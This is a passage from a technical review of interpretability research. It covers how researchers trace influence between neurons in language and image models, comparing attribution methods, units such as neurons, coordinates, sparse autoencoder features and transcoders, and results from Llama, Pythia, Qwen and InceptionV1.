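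Other results are more encouraging. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an index of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds for twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole units instead of connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis choices for one model and task and measured an instability of 0.27 for the resulting circuits, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that some of the variation comes from mixing sentence templates that use different mechanisms.

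Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead counts how often each connection appears across many settings, and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise. This method is more useful for judging a low-scoring neuron, because a neuron that never appears is more likely to be irrelevant than one that appears under some settings.

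A stable trace can still be wrong, because a method that ignores the target would be perfectly stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines 1,000 random deletions in each run and gets an overlap above 0.95 between independent runs on image classifiers. This shows only that the procedure is repeatable.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both stability and specificity. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit then contained the units selected on at least half the prompts. To measure specificity, it compared the accuracy a task lost from removing its own circuit with the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits. Each cell gives the IG-inputs result first and the RelP result second.

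| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in every task. Few neurons recurred across prompts, but the ones that did were much more specific to the task. The name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy.

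A neuron's absence from a task's circuit is therefore poor evidence that it has no influence. It could be among the top 10% on 49% of the prompts and still be left out. The low recurrence could reflect real differences between prompts or errors in the scores. Patching the same neurons on several prompts would help tell which.

### A checking procedure

Suppose the target is a neuron in the 21st layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of a 30-token prompt. Each of the 20 earlier layers has 14,336 neurons at each token, so there are about 8.6 million candidate sources.

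1. Screen all the sources with attribution patching, starting the backward pass at the late neuron. Check whether the embeddings' scores add up to the real change in its activation.
2. Flag the sources whose curvature term is large compared with their estimate or, if the estimate is near zero, compared with the smallest effect that matters. The shared Hessian-vector product covers all of them together.
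3. Correct the flagged estimates and rank the sources again. The shared calculation mixes in interactions, so this ranking should only decide what to patch.
4. Intervene on the top 1,000 one at a time and record the late neuron's activation. This takes 1,000 forward passes. A researcher who only wants to find some influential neurons can stop here.
5. Sample the rest in random subsets to put a limit on the effects that the shortlist missed. Including 1% of 8.6 million sources would patch 86,000 at once, and their effects may not add up. A smaller share is safer but needs more runs for the same precision.

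If the last step uses 10,000 runs, the whole procedure takes about 11,000 forward passes instead of 8.6 million. The researcher should repeat at least the first four steps on reworded prompts and with another reasonable replacement value.

If no patch on the shortlist has much effect and the upper limit on the other neurons' effects is low, then probably no single early neuron changes this late neuron by more than that limit under this kind of patch. The researcher can then patch each early layer as a whole, which takes only 20 more runs. If that changes the late neuron, the early layers influence it through many neurons with small effects, or through neurons that can compensate for each other.

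## Does the choice of unit make influence look diffuse?

Influence can look diffuse because a researcher scores the wrong units. A few early neurons may drive a late one, but each of them writes to thousands of coordinates in its MLP's output. If the researcher scores those coordinates instead of the neurons inside the MLP, the influence of a few neurons is split into thousands of small scores.

### One neuron, many coordinates

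Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If hₙ is the activation of neuron *n* and wₙ is its vector (a column of the down-projection), the MLP output is

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Let g be the gradient of the target with respect to the MLP output m. Activation × gradient gives neuron *n* the score hₙ(wₙ · g) and coordinate *j* of m the score mⱼgⱼ.

Suppose a block has two neurons, each with an activation of 1, and an output with four coordinates. Neuron A's vector is (3, 1, −2, 2), neuron B's is (2, 2, 2, −1), and the target's gradient is (1, −1, 1, 2).

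| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through neuron A | +3 | −1 | −2 | +4 | 4 |
| Through neuron B | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Score of the coordinate | +5 | −3 | 0 | +2 | 4 |

Attribution by neuron gives A a contribution of 4 and B none. Attribution by coordinate spreads the same contribution over three of the four units, one of which has the opposite sign to the other two. Coordinate 3 scores zero only because A and B cancel there. Both sets of scores add up to 4, so a conservation check would not show that one set is more useful than the other.

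The MLP output of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron's vector and the gradient are random apart from a cosine similarity of 0.1, the absolute values of the coordinate scores add up to about six times the neuron's own score, because the positive and negative coordinate scores mostly cancel when summed.

The coordinates of the residual stream are also largely arbitrary. Rotating the stream, and adjusting every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, would change all the coordinate scores but leave the model computing the same function. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Arora and colleagues think this is why neurons make better units. They call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes the model's concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

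### Superposition and learned features

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units too. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

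In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. If so, a correct trace from a late neuron to early neurons may be diffuse because the model spreads each concept over many of them.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the underlying directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector as

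x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a learned direction, called a feature, and each f is its activation. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error. It also penalises the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as x has coordinates.

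The error is not negligible. In their autoencoders it made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of 2024, and newer ones may do better. But tracing needs reconstructions at many layers, and their errors can accumulate.

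### Features against neurons in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Each prompt had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The target was the difference between the probabilities of the two verb forms.

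They scored all units with ten-step integrated gradients and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones. They measured faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. They then removed the circuit and kept the rest to measure completeness, which is how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit and should ideally be zero.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few of the features eliminated the behaviour, but it took removing hundreds of neurons to do the same. This looked like strong evidence that influence is spread across too many neurons to trace.

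The design of the comparison favoured features, however, partly because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it. Their neurons were coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and such units make a concentrated cause look diffuse.

The feature circuits could also include error terms, each of which counts as one node even though it is a vector with hundreds of coordinates. Marks and colleagues recognised that this made the comparison unfair, so they repeated it without the error terms. Leaving out the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Leaving out only the MLP and attention errors did less harm.

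### About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with true MLP neurons. They used the same four kinds of sentence, choosing each circuit with 300 pairs of prompts and testing it on 40 more. The target was the difference between the two verb forms' output scores. For comparison, they tested MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and autoencoder features for all three.

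When Arora and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates that worked equally well. Circuits of features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but this gap closed when they scored the units with RelP instead. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, out of 458,752 neurons at each token position.

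| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers |
| "Neuron" means | Any coordinate of an internal vector | A hidden unit of the MLP, after the nonlinearity |
| Features per coordinate | 64 | 8 |
| Scoring method | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and RelP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it, with RelP |

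The two studies differ in several ways at once, so their headline numbers don't show which difference matters. The comparisons within Llama are more informative because they kept the model, prompts and scoring method the same. Changing only the unit reduced the circuit size by a factor of 100. The choice of unit is therefore probably the main reason the studies disagree, and the scoring method a smaller one.

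The width of the autoencoders probably isn't the explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues found the same 100-fold difference between neurons and MLP outputs, and autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features gave similar results. The pattern also held in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama when they scored units against a baseline of zero instead of a paired prompt.

But neither study tested true neurons in Pythia-70M, so nobody knows how far the figure of 1,500 would have fallen if they had. The model may also matter, because Pythia has the older kind of MLP, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLPs in newer models can hold more concepts while keeping few neurons active.

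The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, but the model needs much more than these neurons to complete the sentence. Only MLP neurons were candidates for the circuit, so all the attention heads kept working normally. The neurons outside the circuit stayed at their average values, which preserves whatever is the same across the prompts.

The most relevant result for tracing influence back to early neurons may be that the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model. A researcher who kept only the top coordinates would find almost nothing in the early layers and might conclude that early neurons had little influence.

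All these measurements concern the output. The same algebra applies to a late neuron, because g can be the gradient of any target. Scoring coordinates should therefore spread out a late neuron's causes too, but Arora and colleagues did not measure whether the factor is also about 100 for late neurons.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. When a feature in layer 5 affects one in layer 6, the influence still passes through the thousands of nonlinear neurons in the MLP between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, which makes circuits through the MLP unmanageably large.

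A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP itself. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, gives the activation of a feature as

a = max(0, x · e + c)

Here x is the input, e is the direction the feature reads, and c is a constant. The feature then multiplies a second vector, the direction it writes, by its activation and adds the result to the output.

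Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Circuit Tracing* with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, using a separate vector for each layer. With ordinary transcoders, an early feature often influences a late one through a chain of features in the layers between, which a cross-layer transcoder can shorten to a single step.

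The next step is to freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their values on the prompt. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of another is then linear, so the input to a late feature *t* is a plain sum:

input to t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ + contributions from the tokens + errors + constants

The weight wₛₜ measures how far the vectors that *s* writes point in the direction that *t* reads, summed over all the layers *s* writes to before *t* reads. If an early feature has an activation of 3 and writes to two layers, with vectors that contribute 0.5 and 0.2 to the weight, its score for the late feature is 3 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 2.1. Because the sum is exact, no gradient has to pass through a flat region and there is no path to average over.

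The same sum works for a real late neuron, because its gate input and its up value each split exactly in this way. The sum leaves out only the neuron's own nonlinear step.

The sum describes exactly how the late feature's input arose on one prompt. It doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the early feature, since other features could switch on or off and attention could shift. Freezing the attention weights also hides which early features determined where the heads attended, as it does in RelP. nuppal tries to address this in GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for the queries and keys, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. Another limitation is that a transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, which it might do through a different computation from the model's.

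### What the error terms hide

A transcoder's output never matches the MLP's exactly. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as an error node at every layer and token position. Error nodes have no inputs, so any trace that reaches one stops there.

Suppose the input to a late feature is 10, with 6 coming from other features and 4 from error nodes. An early feature contributes 1 through the features. It also changes what the MLPs in between compute in a way the transcoder fails to capture, and this adds another 2 through the error nodes. Its true contribution is 3, but its score is 1. If all of its influence went through the error nodes, its score would be zero, but the scores would still add up to 10 and the trace would show no obvious problem.

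The total share from error nodes gives some warning, since a trace with 40% of its input unexplained can easily miss a cause. But it doesn't show which early features are missing.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are the model's own parts and leave no remainder. Arora and colleagues give this as a reason to try neurons before learned features. They also object that Ameisen and colleagues compared their features only with neurons chosen for high activation, not with neurons chosen by the same gradient-based tracing. The latter comparison would show how much the features add beyond neurons.

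Another option is to change the model instead of the units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs, so a late neuron has few direct causes. This makes tracing easier in models trained this way, but it doesn't help with existing models.

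### Are neurons tangled after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition. The standard example is a circuit Cammarata helped find, in which a car feature in an image classifier seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car.

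Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to neurons growing related offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These are preliminary figures from an informal essay, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

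Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream, where the need is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much interference between concepts. If she is right, that would help explain why influence looks so much more diffuse in MLP outputs and the residual stream than in neurons.

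The number of neurons that matter at once determines whether a trace can be short. Researchers have measured this number more directly than whether each neuron has a single function, which mostly affects how easy the trace is to interpret.

### How many neurons matter on one token?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Goodfire's test case for Cammarata's ideas. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

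They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suggests that a researcher tracing influence can leave weakly active neurons off the list of candidate sources, which would shorten it more than tenfold. It also suggests choosing inputs on which the late neuron is strongly active, since those activations affect the model more and are easier to describe.

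Relying on average loss is risky because a late neuron that responds to something rare could depend on weakly active early neurons, and removing them would hardly change the average. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, that a main purpose of this research was to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour. Such behaviour may be nearly absent from ordinary text.

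The figure of 92.2% also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

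inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still went up:

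| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

So both sides can cite the same measurements. The share shows how selective a model is, but the work of tracing depends on the number of neurons. A set of 14,000 neurons has about 100 million possible pairs, and a set of 286,000 has about 41 billion.

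These numbers are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues because the experiments tested different things. The grammar circuit only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages. The loss experiments had to preserve the whole prediction on any text, with the other neurons set to zero, which removes even their constant contribution. Activation strength is also a crude way to choose neurons, because a strongly active neuron may have no effect on the target. Ranking neurons by attribution might preserve the same predictions with fewer. The counts are therefore upper limits on how many neurons a model needs, and a single late neuron probably depends on far fewer.

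inneratom-ai raises one more doubt about expert neurons, which look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The router has already sorted the tokens by the time the neurons see them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. In such models, a trace from a late expert neuron to early neurons could miss part of the explanation, because the router also decides whether the late neuron runs at all. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

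### When influence really is spread out

Better units won't make every trace short. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see what it took to make a model get a fact wrong. It usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread out but still readable.

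The researchers looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so averaging its signed activation over many prompts could hide the effect.

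In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. This matters because a trace concerns one input, and a neuron with several roles across a dataset may have only one on that input. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. An early neuron's output vector should therefore have about the same meaning when it reaches a late neuron many layers on, unless something in between changes or cancels it.

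A long list of small scores can therefore be a correct trace. If the listed neurons have related labels, that is some evidence that the influence is distributed, while a list with no common theme looks more like noise. Readable labels don't prove influence, so the researcher should still patch all the listed neurons at the same time and compare the effect with that of patching a matched set of neurons.

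## What have neuron-to-neuron traces found in image and language models?

Researchers traced connections between neurons in image classifiers before doing so in language models. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014 that names the main object in a photograph.

### Reading connections from the weights

Between neighbouring layers, a researcher can read the connections straight from the trained weights. If neuron *t* reads only the layer just below it, then

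input to t = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where each *a* is the activation of a neuron in the layer below and *b* is a constant. Raising a₁ by 1 changes the input to *t* by exactly w₁, whatever the image. This takes no gradient and no baseline. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, describe circuits in these terms, as linked features and the weights between them.

Image classifiers apply the same detectors everywhere in the picture, so a small grid of weights connects each pair of detectors, with one weight for each relative position. For example, a car detector might have positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of their grid, and from a wheel detector in the lower part of theirs.

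When other layers lie between the two neurons, the weights are much less informative. A researcher can multiply the weights along each path and add up the products, but this treats every neuron in between as if it were on. Suppose an early neuron has a weight of 1 into each of two middle neurons, and the late neuron adds the first and subtracts the second. The products sum to 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests no connection. But raising the early neuron by 1 raises the late neuron's input by 1 on an image that turns on only the first middle neuron, and lowers it by 1 on an image that turns on only the second.

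The problem grows with the number of layers between the two neurons. If an image turns on half the neurons in every layer, only about 1 in 16 of the paths through four intermediate layers has all its neurons on, and the other paths have no effect on the later neuron for that image. Researchers have to run the network on the image to find out which paths are on. Adding up only those paths gives the gradient again, with all the problems described so far.

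In a transformer, an early neuron also has a direct weight to every later neuron at the same position, calculated the same way as the weights between transcoder features. This weight leaves out normalisation and everything the layers in between do with the early neuron's output.

Even between neighbouring layers, researchers can interpret weights only as well as they understand the neurons those weights connect. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), neurons that each responded to unrelated things were a major obstacle to the original research on InceptionV1.

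### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

If a late neuron responds to two unrelated things, different early neurons may drive it in each case. Dreyer and colleagues used this difference to separate the two responses in neurons from the second-to-last layer of three ResNet-family image classifiers. For each neuron, they collected the 100 test images that activated it most. On each image, they used activation × gradient to score how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the images into two groups, so that images in the same group had similar scores.

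One neuron responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and the traces separated its images into those two groups. Another neuron's images separated into lipsticks and boars. Dreyer and colleagues treat each group as a "virtual neuron". To decide which one is active on a new image, they trace the neuron again and pick the group with the most similar scores.

A small invented example shows why they clustered the scores and not the activations. Suppose a late neuron has a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 2 from a corner detector and 0 from a water detector:

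| Image | Activations (fur, corners, water) | Attribution scores (fur, corners, water) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Maze beside a lake | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 2, 0) |

The activations for the dog on the beach are closer to those for the maze than to those for the other dog, because the beach and maze pictures both contain water. The two dogs still have identical attribution scores, because the late neuron ignores water. Dreyer and colleagues found a real case of this in a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Boats or aeroplanes in a picture changed the activations a lot, though they had nothing to do with the neuron's role.

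Images grouped by attribution were more similar within groups and more different between groups than images grouped by activations, as measured with CLIP, a separate model that gives similar images similar vectors. The attribution groups were nearly as good as those made with DINOv2, another image model, which compared the relevant parts of the images directly. The result also held with three, four or five groups.

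This is one of the few experiments whose target is a late neuron rather than the output. It worked well, but it traced back only one layer, which leaves little room for gradients to become noisy or effects to cancel. Dreyer and colleagues leave longer traces to future work. Their test also measures whether the pictures in a group look alike, not whether intervening on the lower neurons changes the late one.

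### Contributions throughout a classifier

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* covers far more of the network, but it measures contributions to the output rather than to later neurons. Its method, CODEC, uses ten-step integrated gradients to score how much every hidden neuron in selected blocks of ResNet-50 contributes to the top class for each of 50,000 images. The researchers then summed the scores within each channel, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these totals to find modes, which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

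At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and this concentration increased towards the output. Many active neurons therefore contributed little to the classifier's answer, which is a reason not to choose source neurons by activation alone.

An early channel with large positive contributions in some parts of an image usually had large negative ones in other parts, but this link weakened in later layers. Adding up a channel's scores could therefore hide much of the influence of early neurons. For example, a channel with contributions of +50 and −48 has a total of only 2, although its neurons push the output strongly in both directions. Researchers tracing influence back to early layers should look at each position separately, or at least keep the positive and negative totals apart.

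The researchers then tested the modes by intervention. They took the two modes most closely associated with the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of channels with the most weight in them. The network became much worse at recognising black widows but stayed about as good on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Modes based on activations needed more channels for the same effect.

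These interventions make it unlikely that the method simply finds channels that matter to every class. The target does not have to be a class score, so a researcher could use the method on a late neuron, but the interventions tested only traces from the output.

### The car detector and the dog neurons

The most disputed trace in InceptionV1 covers a short distance. In this circuit, described earlier, a car detector seemed to feed a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it.

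The Chinese press report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the circuit. Automated research agents traced gradients through it and switched parts of it off. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The signal then passes to later neurons, some for cars and others for dogs.

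If this is right, the original trace correctly found that the car detector influenced these neurons, and only their labels were wrong. Researchers had based the labels partly on images generated to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The network had seen many more pictures of dogs than of cars in training, so the generated images were biased towards dogs. Cammarata's team similarly corrected the label of the famous cat-and-car neuron. They say it detects V shapes, including the faces of foxes and the jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes suppress it.

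When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

This comparison is informative because superposition should depend on how many neurons the network has, and that number didn't change much. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, those neurons should instead have been the hardest to interpret.

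When Cammarata retrains the original architecture, its late layers are still messy, so a researcher tracing its late neurons will have trouble interpreting them. A readable late neuron makes a trace easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the scores of distant early neurons more accurate. The retraced circuit is a single example, which isn't enough to establish whether those scores are accurate.

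Several researchers think the essay claims too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

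Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, because we can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and, more importantly for tracing, that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

After finding the neurons behind subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues looked for the connections between them. For each prompt, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores for the output. They scored each pair by attribution flow, the part of the early neuron's effect on the output that passes through the late one. They compared IG-inputs with ten steps, RelP with the gradient blocked at the MLPs in between, and RelP with the gradient allowed through those MLPs.

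Circuits were built by keeping the strongest connections and dropping any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing ones. RelP with blocking performed best of the three methods. With about 100,000 connections, its circuits preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

The 100,000 connections are at least 20% of the candidates, not 10% as the paper states, because 1,000 neurons form at most 499,500 pairs. The 10% figure would fit a total of 1,000 × 1,000, but that counts every pair in both directions, and influence can only run from earlier neurons to later ones.

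Either way, the circuit is dense. It has 100,000 connections among at most 1,000 neurons, so the average neuron has at least 100 incoming connections. About 200 neurons are enough to control the verb, but the list of what influences each one can still be long.

The experiment is also a fairly indirect test of the connections. As the paper defines it, the test sets the dropped neurons to their average activations and lets the remaining ones influence each other freely. The connection scores affect the result only by determining which neurons stay in the circuit, so a method could do well by keeping the right neurons even if it connected them wrongly. A stricter test would use path patching to cut individual connections while leaving both neurons in place.

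### Why blocking may have helped

Any influence through a third neuron must pass through an MLP, so blocking the gradient at the MLPs in between leaves only the direct effect. Arora and colleagues don't explain why this worked better than using total effects, but one plausible reason is that total effects count the same influence many times. Suppose 20 neurons form a chain in which each one drives only the next. Only 19 pairs are directly connected, but all 190 pairs have a total effect. A list of the strongest connections may then fill up with indirect pairs from one chain and leave out other parts of the circuit.

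Blocking also leaves less to approximate. RelP already freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scales, so with the MLPs blocked, everything between the two neurons is linear. Only the late neuron's own gate and product still need an approximation. Without blocking, a gradient from the last layer to the first passes through 30 gated MLPs, and each one can add error.

Direct effects miss any early neuron that acts on the late one only through other neurons. The researcher can still follow such a chain one connection at a time, but only if every neuron in it is among the 1,000 on the shortlist. The total effect is the right measure of whether an early neuron affects the late one at all, though it is harder to estimate.

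### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace how another model answers this kind of question, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary neurons would give similar results.

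The target was the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They then chose by hand 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the model's top answer? |
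|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The groups match those in Anthropic's study, although the model and units differ. Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups this way changed the model's top answer as their labels suggested. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of another state.

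Arora and colleagues also steered one of the "say a capital" neurons, in layer 23, on 50 similar questions, using multipliers from 0 to 2. On most of them, steering this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

The steering results are good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but weaker evidence for the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because the experiments measured only the output. To show that the Dallas neurons drive the Texas neurons, a researcher would have to patch the Dallas neurons and measure the effect on the Texas neurons' activations.

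Arora and colleagues also picked the 23 neurons, which are 9% of the circuit, because their descriptions made sense, and this favoured a simple explanation. The other 234 neurons may be doing things that don't fit the six groups. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group from a wide range, which makes it easier to find an effect.

The "state" neurons had high attribution scores, yet steering them left Austin as the top answer. Other neurons may have compensated, the effect may have been too small to move Austin from first place, or the attribution scores may have been wrong. Measuring the change in Austin's score would help to separate these explanations.

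The choice of target matters here too. If Austin and Houston are both among the five most likely tokens, a neuron that raises Austin's score by 1 and lowers Houston's by 1 has no effect on the sum of the five scores. The trace would therefore give the neuron a score of zero, even though it favors Austin, the correct answer, over Houston. The difference between the two cities' scores would be a better target for finding such neurons.

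### The 12 neurons left out

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, each from a different layer between layer 2 and layer 23. These neurons had appeared in the traces for every dataset, at many token positions. They are always active, so the researchers judged that they provided no useful information about any particular task.

Such neurons are probably a product of the baseline. These traces compared each activation with zero, which credits a neuron with its whole activation even if that activation rarely changes. If the baseline is another prompt, a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero and doesn't need to be removed by hand.

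Removing these 12 neurons makes the trace more specific to the task, but it doesn't show that they have no influence. A late neuron might still depend on them being on, just as the model in Yavuz's experiment depended on the nearly constant neurons. A researcher can leave them out to study what distinguishes Dallas from other cities, but should include them to find everything that keeps the late neuron active.

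### Neurons that track the last digit

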